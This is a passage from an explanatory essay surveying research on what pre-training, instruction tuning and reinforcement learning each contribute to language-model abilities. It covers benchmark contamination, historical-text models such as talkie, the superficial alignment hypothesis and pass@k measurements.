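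With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The gains were large on tasks unlike ordinary text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and smaller on tasks that resemble it, such as finishing a story. Web pages rarely state two sentences and then ask whether one follows from the other, so a base model's training text contains few examples of an answer coming next.

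FLAN therefore shows that tuning after pre-training also contributes to zero-shot ability. But the effect of the tuning depended on what the network had already learned. It made large models better at unfamiliar kinds of task, but made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at them.

### Were the tasks really new?

A high score on a supposedly new task means little if the task was in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) compared how GPT-3 and several other models performed on datasets released before and after developers collected the models' training data. The models did surprisingly better on the older datasets, even after allowing for difficulty. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, they rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer would. These were early models,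 but the result casts doubt on how much of their apparent zero-shot ability was real.

Developers now try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, training examples that are harder to catch because they teach the solution to a test question in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of its pre-training data, and found duplicates of every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and of 76 per cent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. The reinforcement learning data also contained at least 49.5 per cent of a logic test, ZebraLogic, word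 for word, an error the Olmo team has since corrected.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such duplicates help. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on that half rose from 66 per cent to about 86 per cent, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training. In a more realistic test, they mixed in four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate they had estimated for MBPP. In three models, accuracy on the left-out half was still 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

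Olmo 3's accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, so the team calls the improvement "shallow generalization". But the model had been near chance on that test from the start, which makes it a poor check on whether skills transfer. For Python problems, the training did raise accuracy on a second benchmark, from 55 to 67 per cent. The models learned more than individual answers, but what they learned often seemed to apply only to one style of question. A model can therefore have had a lot of practice at a kind of question without having seen the one it is asked. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is an illusion.

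Contamination affects rankings much less than scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models did on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect training on the test questions, since a model trained on them at a high learning rate fell 17 places on the paraphrased mathematics questions. But the public models date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, and paraphrasing does not reveal whether all of them were trained on similar problems. Such training would leave the ranking intact but exaggerate how well each model handles unfamiliar problems.

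Choosing questions about later events does not always solve the problem. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper about a physics olympiad, explains that a model's "knowledge cutoff" usually refers to its pre-training data. Developers often reuse one base model for several releases, each of which may have newer post-training data. An exam held after the cutoff could therefore be in the training data if it was available before the model's release.

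A model can also beat chance by guessing, without remembering the answers. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2 per cent. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, where 0.5 normally means guessing. It could not have known about those quarters, so its general assumptions about dates probably happened to fit. The best control for contamination is therefore a model that cannot have seen the answers, so they compared modern models with versions of a small model that had read only text from before each year in question. Six of the seven modern models scored higher, which means they had some memory of which years were good.

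### Models that have read nothing modern

A model trained only on old text offers a stricter test, because its training data cannot contain examples of modern tasks. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

The team tested a series of such models on Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. Each prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at a problem. The share of problems solved at least once (pass@100) grew slowly with the amount of training but stayed far below that of matching models trained on web text. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet.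 The model wrote the decoding function by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. But it had 100 attempts and the right code was already in the prompt, so it could also have changed the one character by luck, and a single example can't rule that out. Luck alone would be a poor explanation for the steady rise with more training, though. These models probably have a small ability to learn an unfamiliar kind of task from a prompt, so most of the programming ability of modern base models must come from the programs in their training data.

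On other tests the gap was smaller. The team built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on web pages. The twin did better on average, especially on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models did about equally well at basic language understanding and number work. Talkie also learned from worse text, because software had transcribed its books from scans and made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, a model trained on such text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised that to 70 per cent.

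In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other models on school science questions (ARC) and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They also selected HellaSwag scenes about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a current language model rewrite some of them in older prose. Random guessing would get about 25 per cent of the answers right on each test.

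| Model | Training text ends | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag, timeless subjects | HellaSwag, older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 7.24 billion weights | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie, 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

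TypewriterLM's score on the hard science questions is barely above guessing, though Luo and colleagues take it as a sign of "nontrivial reasoning capability". In the last two columns, Qwen3-4B, a modern model from Alibaba, led talkie by 15 points on scenes in modern English but by less than 2 points on scenes in older prose. Much of its advantage on this test apparently came from familiarity with the style of the questions.

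No historical model so far has been completely free of modern text. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt's laws. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that a library had filed under the year of its first issue. Such leaks matter for questions about history, but they matter less for the Python test because a preface added later or a misdated journal is unlikely to contain much code. Instruction tuning can also introduce modern influence, since the talkie team used a Claude model to judge talkie's answers during later training.

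### Text made for training

GPT-2's developers looked for naturally occurring examples of tasks on the web. Developers of current models write many of the examples themselves or have other models write them. Synthetic text makes up a large share of the K2 Team's pre-training data, and Olmo 3's mid-training included instructions and worked reasoning, so "internet text" no longer accurately describes what such base models have learned from.

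Developers commonly have a language model rewrite web pages. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues used one to turn noisy pages into cleaner prose or into questions and answers. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten pages reached the same quality about three times as fast, and the resulting models were slightly better at answering questions without being shown examples. The developers supplied the question-and-answer form, though the facts still came from the web. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that rewriting can also produce many semantic duplicates. They expect the true rate in leading companies' private training data to be higher than their count for Olmo 3.

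Base models from different years are hard to compare because their training text differs. A base model from 2026 may follow an instruction because it was trained on thousands of instructions with answers, whereas GPT-2 was trained only on what people happened to post. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in 2024 that newer base models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Most of the advantage disappeared when the team gave all the models the same extra training on the type of task in the test, probably because the newer models had already had more of that training.

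Levine and colleagues also note that almost all modern models are closely related, because they learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. Some of what researchers believe about language models in general may therefore be true only of models that learned from the web.

### Has generality already arrived?

In their October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. They compared that year's chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but that people could program for any calculation. Historians now call ENIAC the first general-purpose electronic computer.

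Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system narrow if it does only the tasks its designers planned for, and general if it can go beyond them. A chess program is narrow, and so is a system trained on fifty tasks, because it does only the fifty its engineers thought of. A language model can attempt anything a user can describe. Their example is "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model can look for such pairs as soon as it has read the definition. They consider in-context learning the key ability because it extends a model's range from tasks in the training text to tasks that someone can put into words. They also point to translation between pairs of languages that had no examples in the training data.

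Some researchers treat generality as a matter of degree, measured on many scales, and separate it from consciousness. They argue that a good test of ability should be enough to establish intelligence, even if critics think real intelligence requires a particular mechanism, such as explicit logical symbols. In their view, a critic who thinks the test is too easy should propose a better one.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within weeks in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They accused the pair of lowering the standard for AGI, since earlier definitions had required reliability as well as range. The models of 2023 invented facts, broke the rules of chess and failed at five-digit multiplication. Those failures are now three years old and are weak evidence about current systems.

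Marcus and Davis's other arguments have held up better. They objected that nobody outside the companies knew what the models had trained on, including how many law exams GPT-4 had seen. This matters because the case for generality depends on the tasks being new to the model, and later work on contamination has shown that the concern was justified. They also argued that nobody can identify the most important parts of AGI before someone has built it.

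They added that being useful for many purposes is not the same as being intelligent. Graphics chips were designed for games and turned out to be good for training neural networks, but nobody calls the chips intelligent. This comparison is less convincing, because a graphics chip needs a new program for each new job, whereas a language model needs only a description or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had stressed this difference.

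If general intelligence means competence across many tasks, including new ones, the base models of 2023 could clearly do many tasks, but the evidence that they could do new ones was weaker. The results on reversed labels and three-digit sums show that large models can go beyond stored answers. However, the historical models wrote small Python programs, which suggests that prediction alone does not enable a model to do tasks very different from those in its text. These models are much smaller than current base models, and their results were still improving with scale.

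### Is the intelligence in the text?

Another explanation is that the reasoning was already in the text people wrote, and the network learned it from there. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that longer texts contain more thought. Grammar rules are almost enough to produce a single sentence, but a paragraph needs logic, and a good scientific paper has an argument built into its structure. A network that learns to continue papers, debates and stories will therefore also learn some of the patterns of reasoning that shaped them. This would explain why these systems can perform deduction even though developers didn't program them to do it.

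Kelly thinks learning from text also limits these models, because text records knowledge and argument well but captures little of intuition or of learning from experience over time. He expects those abilities to require other advances, such as methods that let a model keep learning, rather than more text and larger networks.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". It argues that these models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies did before them. A library makes its readers more capable, and a market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but neither is an intelligent agent. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) likewise calls it a category error to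 see large models as future agents with motives of their own.

Shalizi's notebook describes a mechanism that fits this view. To predict the next word, one could find every earlier passage that resembled the current one, see which words came next and take a weighted average. A language model no longer has the passages, but Shalizi thinks its weights achieve something similar by smoothing over many related contexts. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the outline of a talk, he calls the result "mechanized intellect". He writes that users believe they are dealing with an artificial mind but are really in a social relationship with everyone who wrote the source texts.

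The failures of the historical models support part of this. They can hardly program without programs to learn from, so modern models' skill comes largely from the code people posted. But a model may still have an ability that originated with other people. A student who learns calculus from a textbook uses Newton and Leibniz's method, yet can solve problems that neither of them saw. The comparison with a library is weakest here, since a library cannot apply one book's method to a question from another. CompressARC also solved some of its puzzles with no training text, so not all problem-solving comes from other people's writing.

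### A proof that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

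Training data contamination can't explain this result, because nobody had a proof that could have leaked. The result is also strong evidence against the view in Shalizi's outline, from April of the same year, that generative AI is not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". A defender of the text-as-source view can still point out that the proof rests on more than a century and a half of published mathematics, but so would any human mathematician's proof.

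Models do less well in tests on everyday research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research organisation Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results are closer to what Farrell and colleagues would predict of a technology for reusing what people have already written.

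The contrast may exist because a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a system has chosen the most important finding in a set of data. A system working on a proof can therefore try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. If so, much of the difference may come from later training and the software that runs the attempts. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

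Claude and the models in Epoch's tests combine pre-training with later training and software, so neither the proof nor the research results can be credited to pre-training alone. To separate these contributions, researchers need experiments that start from the same base model and change only one later step.

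## What does instruction tuning add to a base model?

Instruction tuning usually comes soon after pre-training, and its effect is easiest to see in how a model responds to a plain question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes how base models tend to repeat the question, ask further questions, supply background, or give an answer that is rambling or not very helpful.

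People who work with base models therefore give them text to continue instead of asking questions. For example, Khalil and Mourad (*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, 2026) wanted a base version of Google's Gemma 3 to give the areas of lakes and other places. They wrote several complete sentences, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", and then began another about the place they were interested in. The model continued it with a number.

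Instruction tuning trains a base model to follow a question with an answer, so users no longer have to word a prompt so that an answer is its likely continuation. In the training examples, developers mark which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. A special token often marks the end of each turn, so the model also learns when to stop. Researchers disagree about whether it learns much more than that.

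### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training, such as instruction tuning, teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to teach those formats.

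To test this, they tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. They took 750 examples from web forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The questions varied widely, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, and 65 per cent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team had tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training set, which had contained none, greatly improved its longer conversations.

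This is good evidence that a model can quickly learn the manner of an assistant, but weaker evidence about ability, because people comparing two answers side by side may reward a clear and friendly style. GPT-4 also won 57 per cent of its comparisons.

Lin and colleagues compared a tuned Llama 2 model with its base model token by token. They had the tuned model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Many of the remaining tokens related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the facts in the answers mostly came from tokens the base model also ranked first.

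Lin and colleagues then tried to make base models act as assistants without any tuning, by putting a set of instructions and three example answers in the prompt. With this prompt, the stronger base models matched or beat their tuned versions, including the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had also trained with human feedback.

The token counts probably understate the effect of tuning. The base model received the tuned model's earlier words at every step, so it never had to start an answer or recover from its own mistakes. A single token can also determine what follows, as when "However" leads to a refusal instead of a recipe. Lin and colleagues studied chat models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) examines models trained to reason at length and concludes that their reasoning abilities "might not be as superficial".

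### Measuring the claim in bits

Part of the disagreement arises because Zhou and colleagues did not precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced these terms with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

In their definition, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs with their probabilities, a set of possible outputs, and a rule for scoring an output. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

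C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

where P is a program and len(P) is its length in bits. Suppose that T is solving school mathematics problems and δ is 90 per cent. The shortest program is presumably very long, since it has to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. Now let the program use the weights θ of a language model without counting their size:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

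The difference between the two lengths is how much information the weights contain about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the team built short programs in several ways and measured their lengths. Each length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program.

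- In the data route, the program contains some training examples and tunes the model on them before it answers anything. The team uses the model itself to compress the examples batch by batch, as in a prequential code.
- In the parameter route, the program contains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and adds them to the model.
- In the prompt route, the program contains compressed instructions or worked examples and places them before each question.

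The length includes the Python script and everything stored with it. It leaves out standard software libraries and all the work that went into finding the program.

### From bytes to gigabytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo 3, which have 7 billion and 32 billion. Their main results use the weights from the end of the first stage of pre-training, before mid-training, when developers add more instructions and worked reasoning.

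On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, these base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph) raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. Much of that program was probably the script, since the scripts for the prompt route take up 3,704 bits even without a prompt. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, reached 78.4 per cent. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

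Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples did so among the medium-length ones, and adapters did so among the longest. LIMA's training examples and Lin and colleagues' prompts therefore belong on the same scale, as two ways of giving a model a small amount of information.

Reaching the best score took much longer programs. In a comparison of training stages, the smaller Olmo 3, starting from its pre-trained weights, reached its best mathematics score of 67.6 per cent with a program of about 0.6 megabytes. Its best score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, took about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3's mathematics score stopped rising only at 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights, so this program in effect replaced the model. The shortest program that would work is probably far smaller, because the team's largest set of training data takes up less than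 4 megabytes, and a program could in principle repeat the tuning from that data.

After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, barely changed the scores. For the smaller Olmo 3, post-training therefore made the program needed for top performance about 500 times shorter in mathematics and 2,500 times shorter in instruction following. Some of this effect may come from training for the tests, because post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for these two benchmarks.

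### Does a cheaper ability count as a new one?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see their results as support for the hypothesis. In their view, pre-training makes strong performance possible, and post-training makes it easy to reach. On this view, post-training is like the combination to a safe, which gives access to the contents but doesn't supply them. A six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits, however much the safe holds.

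The comparison does not work when post-training raises the best achievable score. SmolLM3's best mathematics score was 58.4 per cent starting from the pre-trained weights and 82.8 per cent starting from the post-trained weights. The team found no program of any length that raised the pre-trained model's score to 82.8 per cent. Such a program may exist, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would be short.

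Program length also does not measure how much computation the program uses. A short program can train a strong chess player from the rules alone if it runs for long enough, although the rules contain no strategy. Pre-trained weights clearly matter, since no program got the smaller Olmo 3 above 1.1 per cent in mathematics when its weights were random. But a short program in the data route could mean either that the model already had the skill or that it was ready to learn it from a few examples.

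Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose separating training that makes a model's existing behaviours more reliable ("elicitation") from training that makes new ones possible in practice ("creation"). A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so in a strict sense it can already produce any answer. They therefore count a behaviour as existing only if the model can produce it with a realistic number of attempts and amount of computation. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, training it to succeed every time is elicitation, but the same improvement would be creation if it had started at once in a trillion.

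By this test, instruction tuning can either create an ability or elicit one, depending on who wrote the examples. Li and Liu note that examples from a stronger model can teach behaviours that the base model would almost never produce. The two approaches can therefore give different results. A few kilobytes of such examples would make a short program, which counts in favour of the hypothesis, but they could still create an ability in Li and Liu's sense. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops another information-based measure for distinguishing teaching from elicitation.

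If a short program is enough to bring out an ability in a base model, that is good evidence that most of the information behind the ability came from pre-training. But a model that fails until someone adds a megabyte of carefully chosen data does not have the ability in a way that helps users. Instruction tuning can therefore add a lot of usable ability while adding very little information.

### Gains that go beyond format

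In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed that comparisons of style can be misleading. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent of GSM8K problems right and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent.

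They also tuned several Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps. The scores kept rising, roughly following

score ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. In mathematics and multi-step questions, the team sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, but mistakes in reasoning kept falling as the models trained on more. The trend was similar on a private set of new mathematics problems, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation.

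This is strong evidence against the idea that a few examples bring out everything a model can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their version of the hypothesis includes a target score. A model may need only a few hundred bytes to reach 70 per cent and far more to reach 90. This makes the hypothesis compatible with steady gains from more data but also weaker, since they name no score or program length at which it would fail. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar split between form and reasoning in a small OLMo 2 model, which learned the form from minimal instruction tuning and improved its reasoning in later reinforcement learning.

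Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning helps a model use facts that are missing from its pre-training data. They collected 100 news events that happened after that data ended and wrote a two-step question about each. In one, the model had to name the father of the singer whose song had the most Spotify streams in 2023. When the prompt included the relevant event, base Llama 3 8B answered 34 per cent correctly, and a copy tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71 per cent. A copy tuned on LIMA's examples reached 48 per cent, so part of the gain came from learning to answer at all. The other 23 points suggest that practice at multi-step questions made the model better at combining new facts with old ones.

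### When tuning makes answers worse

Tuning can also make facts harder to retrieve. Khalil and Mourad gave the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B the same unfinished sentences about the areas of 100 places, and sampled several answers to each. The most common answer was within 5 per cent of the true area for 88 places with the base version and 58 with the tuned version. The right figure appeared in at least one sample for 95 places with the base version and 69 with the tuned version.

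Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. Their test shows that the right answers became rare, but 8 to 12 samples per wording are too few to show that they were gone. The loss was also much smaller in Gemma 2 27B, at 8 places, so it depends on how the developers tune a model. The loss is still a problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis, because the tuned version recalled less even though both versions had the same format to continue.

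In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked inside the networks to see whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses those representations. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. Each model had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

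To measure what a model represented, Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers that work on the network's internal numbers. To measure its answers, Laubrock compared the probabilities that it gave to the German words for "AI" and "human". Both results use the same scale, called d′:

d′ = √2 · z(A)

Here A is the share of pairs of one AI text and one human text in which the AI text gets the higher "AI" score. The function z converts this share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 1 means ranking 76 per cent of pairs correctly. A negative d′ means the judge tends to rank texts the wrong way round.

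The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on chats, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. Simple word counts did about as well, so the clues were easy to find. The models' own answers were often close to guessing or worse. When the base and post-trained versions were given the same prompt, post-training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, or from ranking about 88 per cent of pairs correctly to about 68 per cent.

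Results varied a lot around the average. Scores fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and rewording the prompt changed individual results considerably. Many models also gave the same final answer to almost every text, so the scores often reflect small differences in probability rather than different answers.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true statements perfectly in every base model, but some of the models could not answer correctly. The table gives d′, which has a maximum possible value of 4.54, for four models. It leaves out the two Gemma models because their base versions seldom replied with "True" or "False".

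| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The tuning data may explain why the two judgments changed in different directions. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. To test the effect of adding such examples, Laubrock tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and also gave some of the copies about 2,000 news articles correctly labeled "human" or "AI".

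Tuning on the labelled articles raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats. The features that distinguish AI news from human news tend to indicate the opposite in chat messages, and the model applied what it had learned to both. The probes showed almost no change in how the network represented the texts. A small amount of tuning can therefore improve or worsen how a model uses information it already has. Tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official tuning, so its cause remains unknown.

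Laubrock calls the results partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fit the claim that the information comes from pre-training, but they fit much less well with the claim that tuning only selects a format, since judging a statement correctly is not a question of format.

### Where tuning changes the network

If tuning changed only how a model presents its answers, its effects should be mostly near the network's output. Laubrock tested this by joining the lower layers of either the base or the tuned model to the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before instruction tuning and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the tuned one scored 0.59, and the reverse combination scored −0.50. Weights in the early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference. However, both hybrids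 scored outside the range of the two original models, so joining the layers must have had effects of its own. For negated statements, the weights that mattered were mostly in the middle layers.

Laubrock also swapped the networks' internal numbers at selected parts of the prompt. Halfway through the network, swapping the numbers for the question and answer cue, which follow the text being judged, transferred the whole effect of tuning, while swapping those for the text itself had no effect. By that depth, tuning had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers of Apertus, it had also changed how the network represented the text.

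Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations (1 means the same arrangement) stayed above 0.98 for most of the network, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When they fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight model, the weights also changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

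The two studies can both be right, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A small change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they tuned only one part of the network. OLMo 2 7B solved 37.5 per cent of GSM8K problems when they added extra weights to a single block of layers away from both the input and the output, compared with 28 per cent when they spread the extra weights across all layers. The 1-billion-weight model solved only 13.5 per cent when they tuned just the block nearest the output, compared with 19 per cent when they tuned all layers.

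Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise found that training only the output layer needed longer programs and gave lower scores than their other methods. Instruction tuning can be superficial in that it adds little information, but its most useful changes are often deep in the network.

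## Does reinforcement learning create new ability or draw out what was there?

Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and learns from their scores, so it could in principle discover methods that nobody has shown it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did this in Go, starting from random play and becoming stronger than any human. A language model starts from pre-trained weights, though, and reinforcement learning may only make it more likely to give good answers it could already write.

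### Learning from a checker

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of attempts at each training problem. A checking program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

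Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit because the checker scores the attempt as a whole. Useful steps still become more likely over time because they appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones.

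*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because all the rewards equal the average and every advantage is therefore zero. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a right answer. Training therefore works mainly on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, which is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to draw out ability more than it creates it. But progress on easier problems also changes the model, and may enable it to solve harder ones.

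### Counting many attempts

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it has become more reliable on problems it used to solve occasionally. To separate the two, researchers let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the usual estimate for that problem is

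pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With 3 right answers in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30 per cent and pass@5 is 92 per cent.

When k is small, pass@k measures reliability. When k is large, it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented test with two problems:

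| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Before training, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer to each problem. Training makes the model very good at A but also moves it away from the unusual approach that sometimes solved B. Single attempts then succeed four times as often as before, but B usually goes unsolved even with 256 attempts.

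### Where base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and followed its scores on those problems and on 821 others that it had not trained on:

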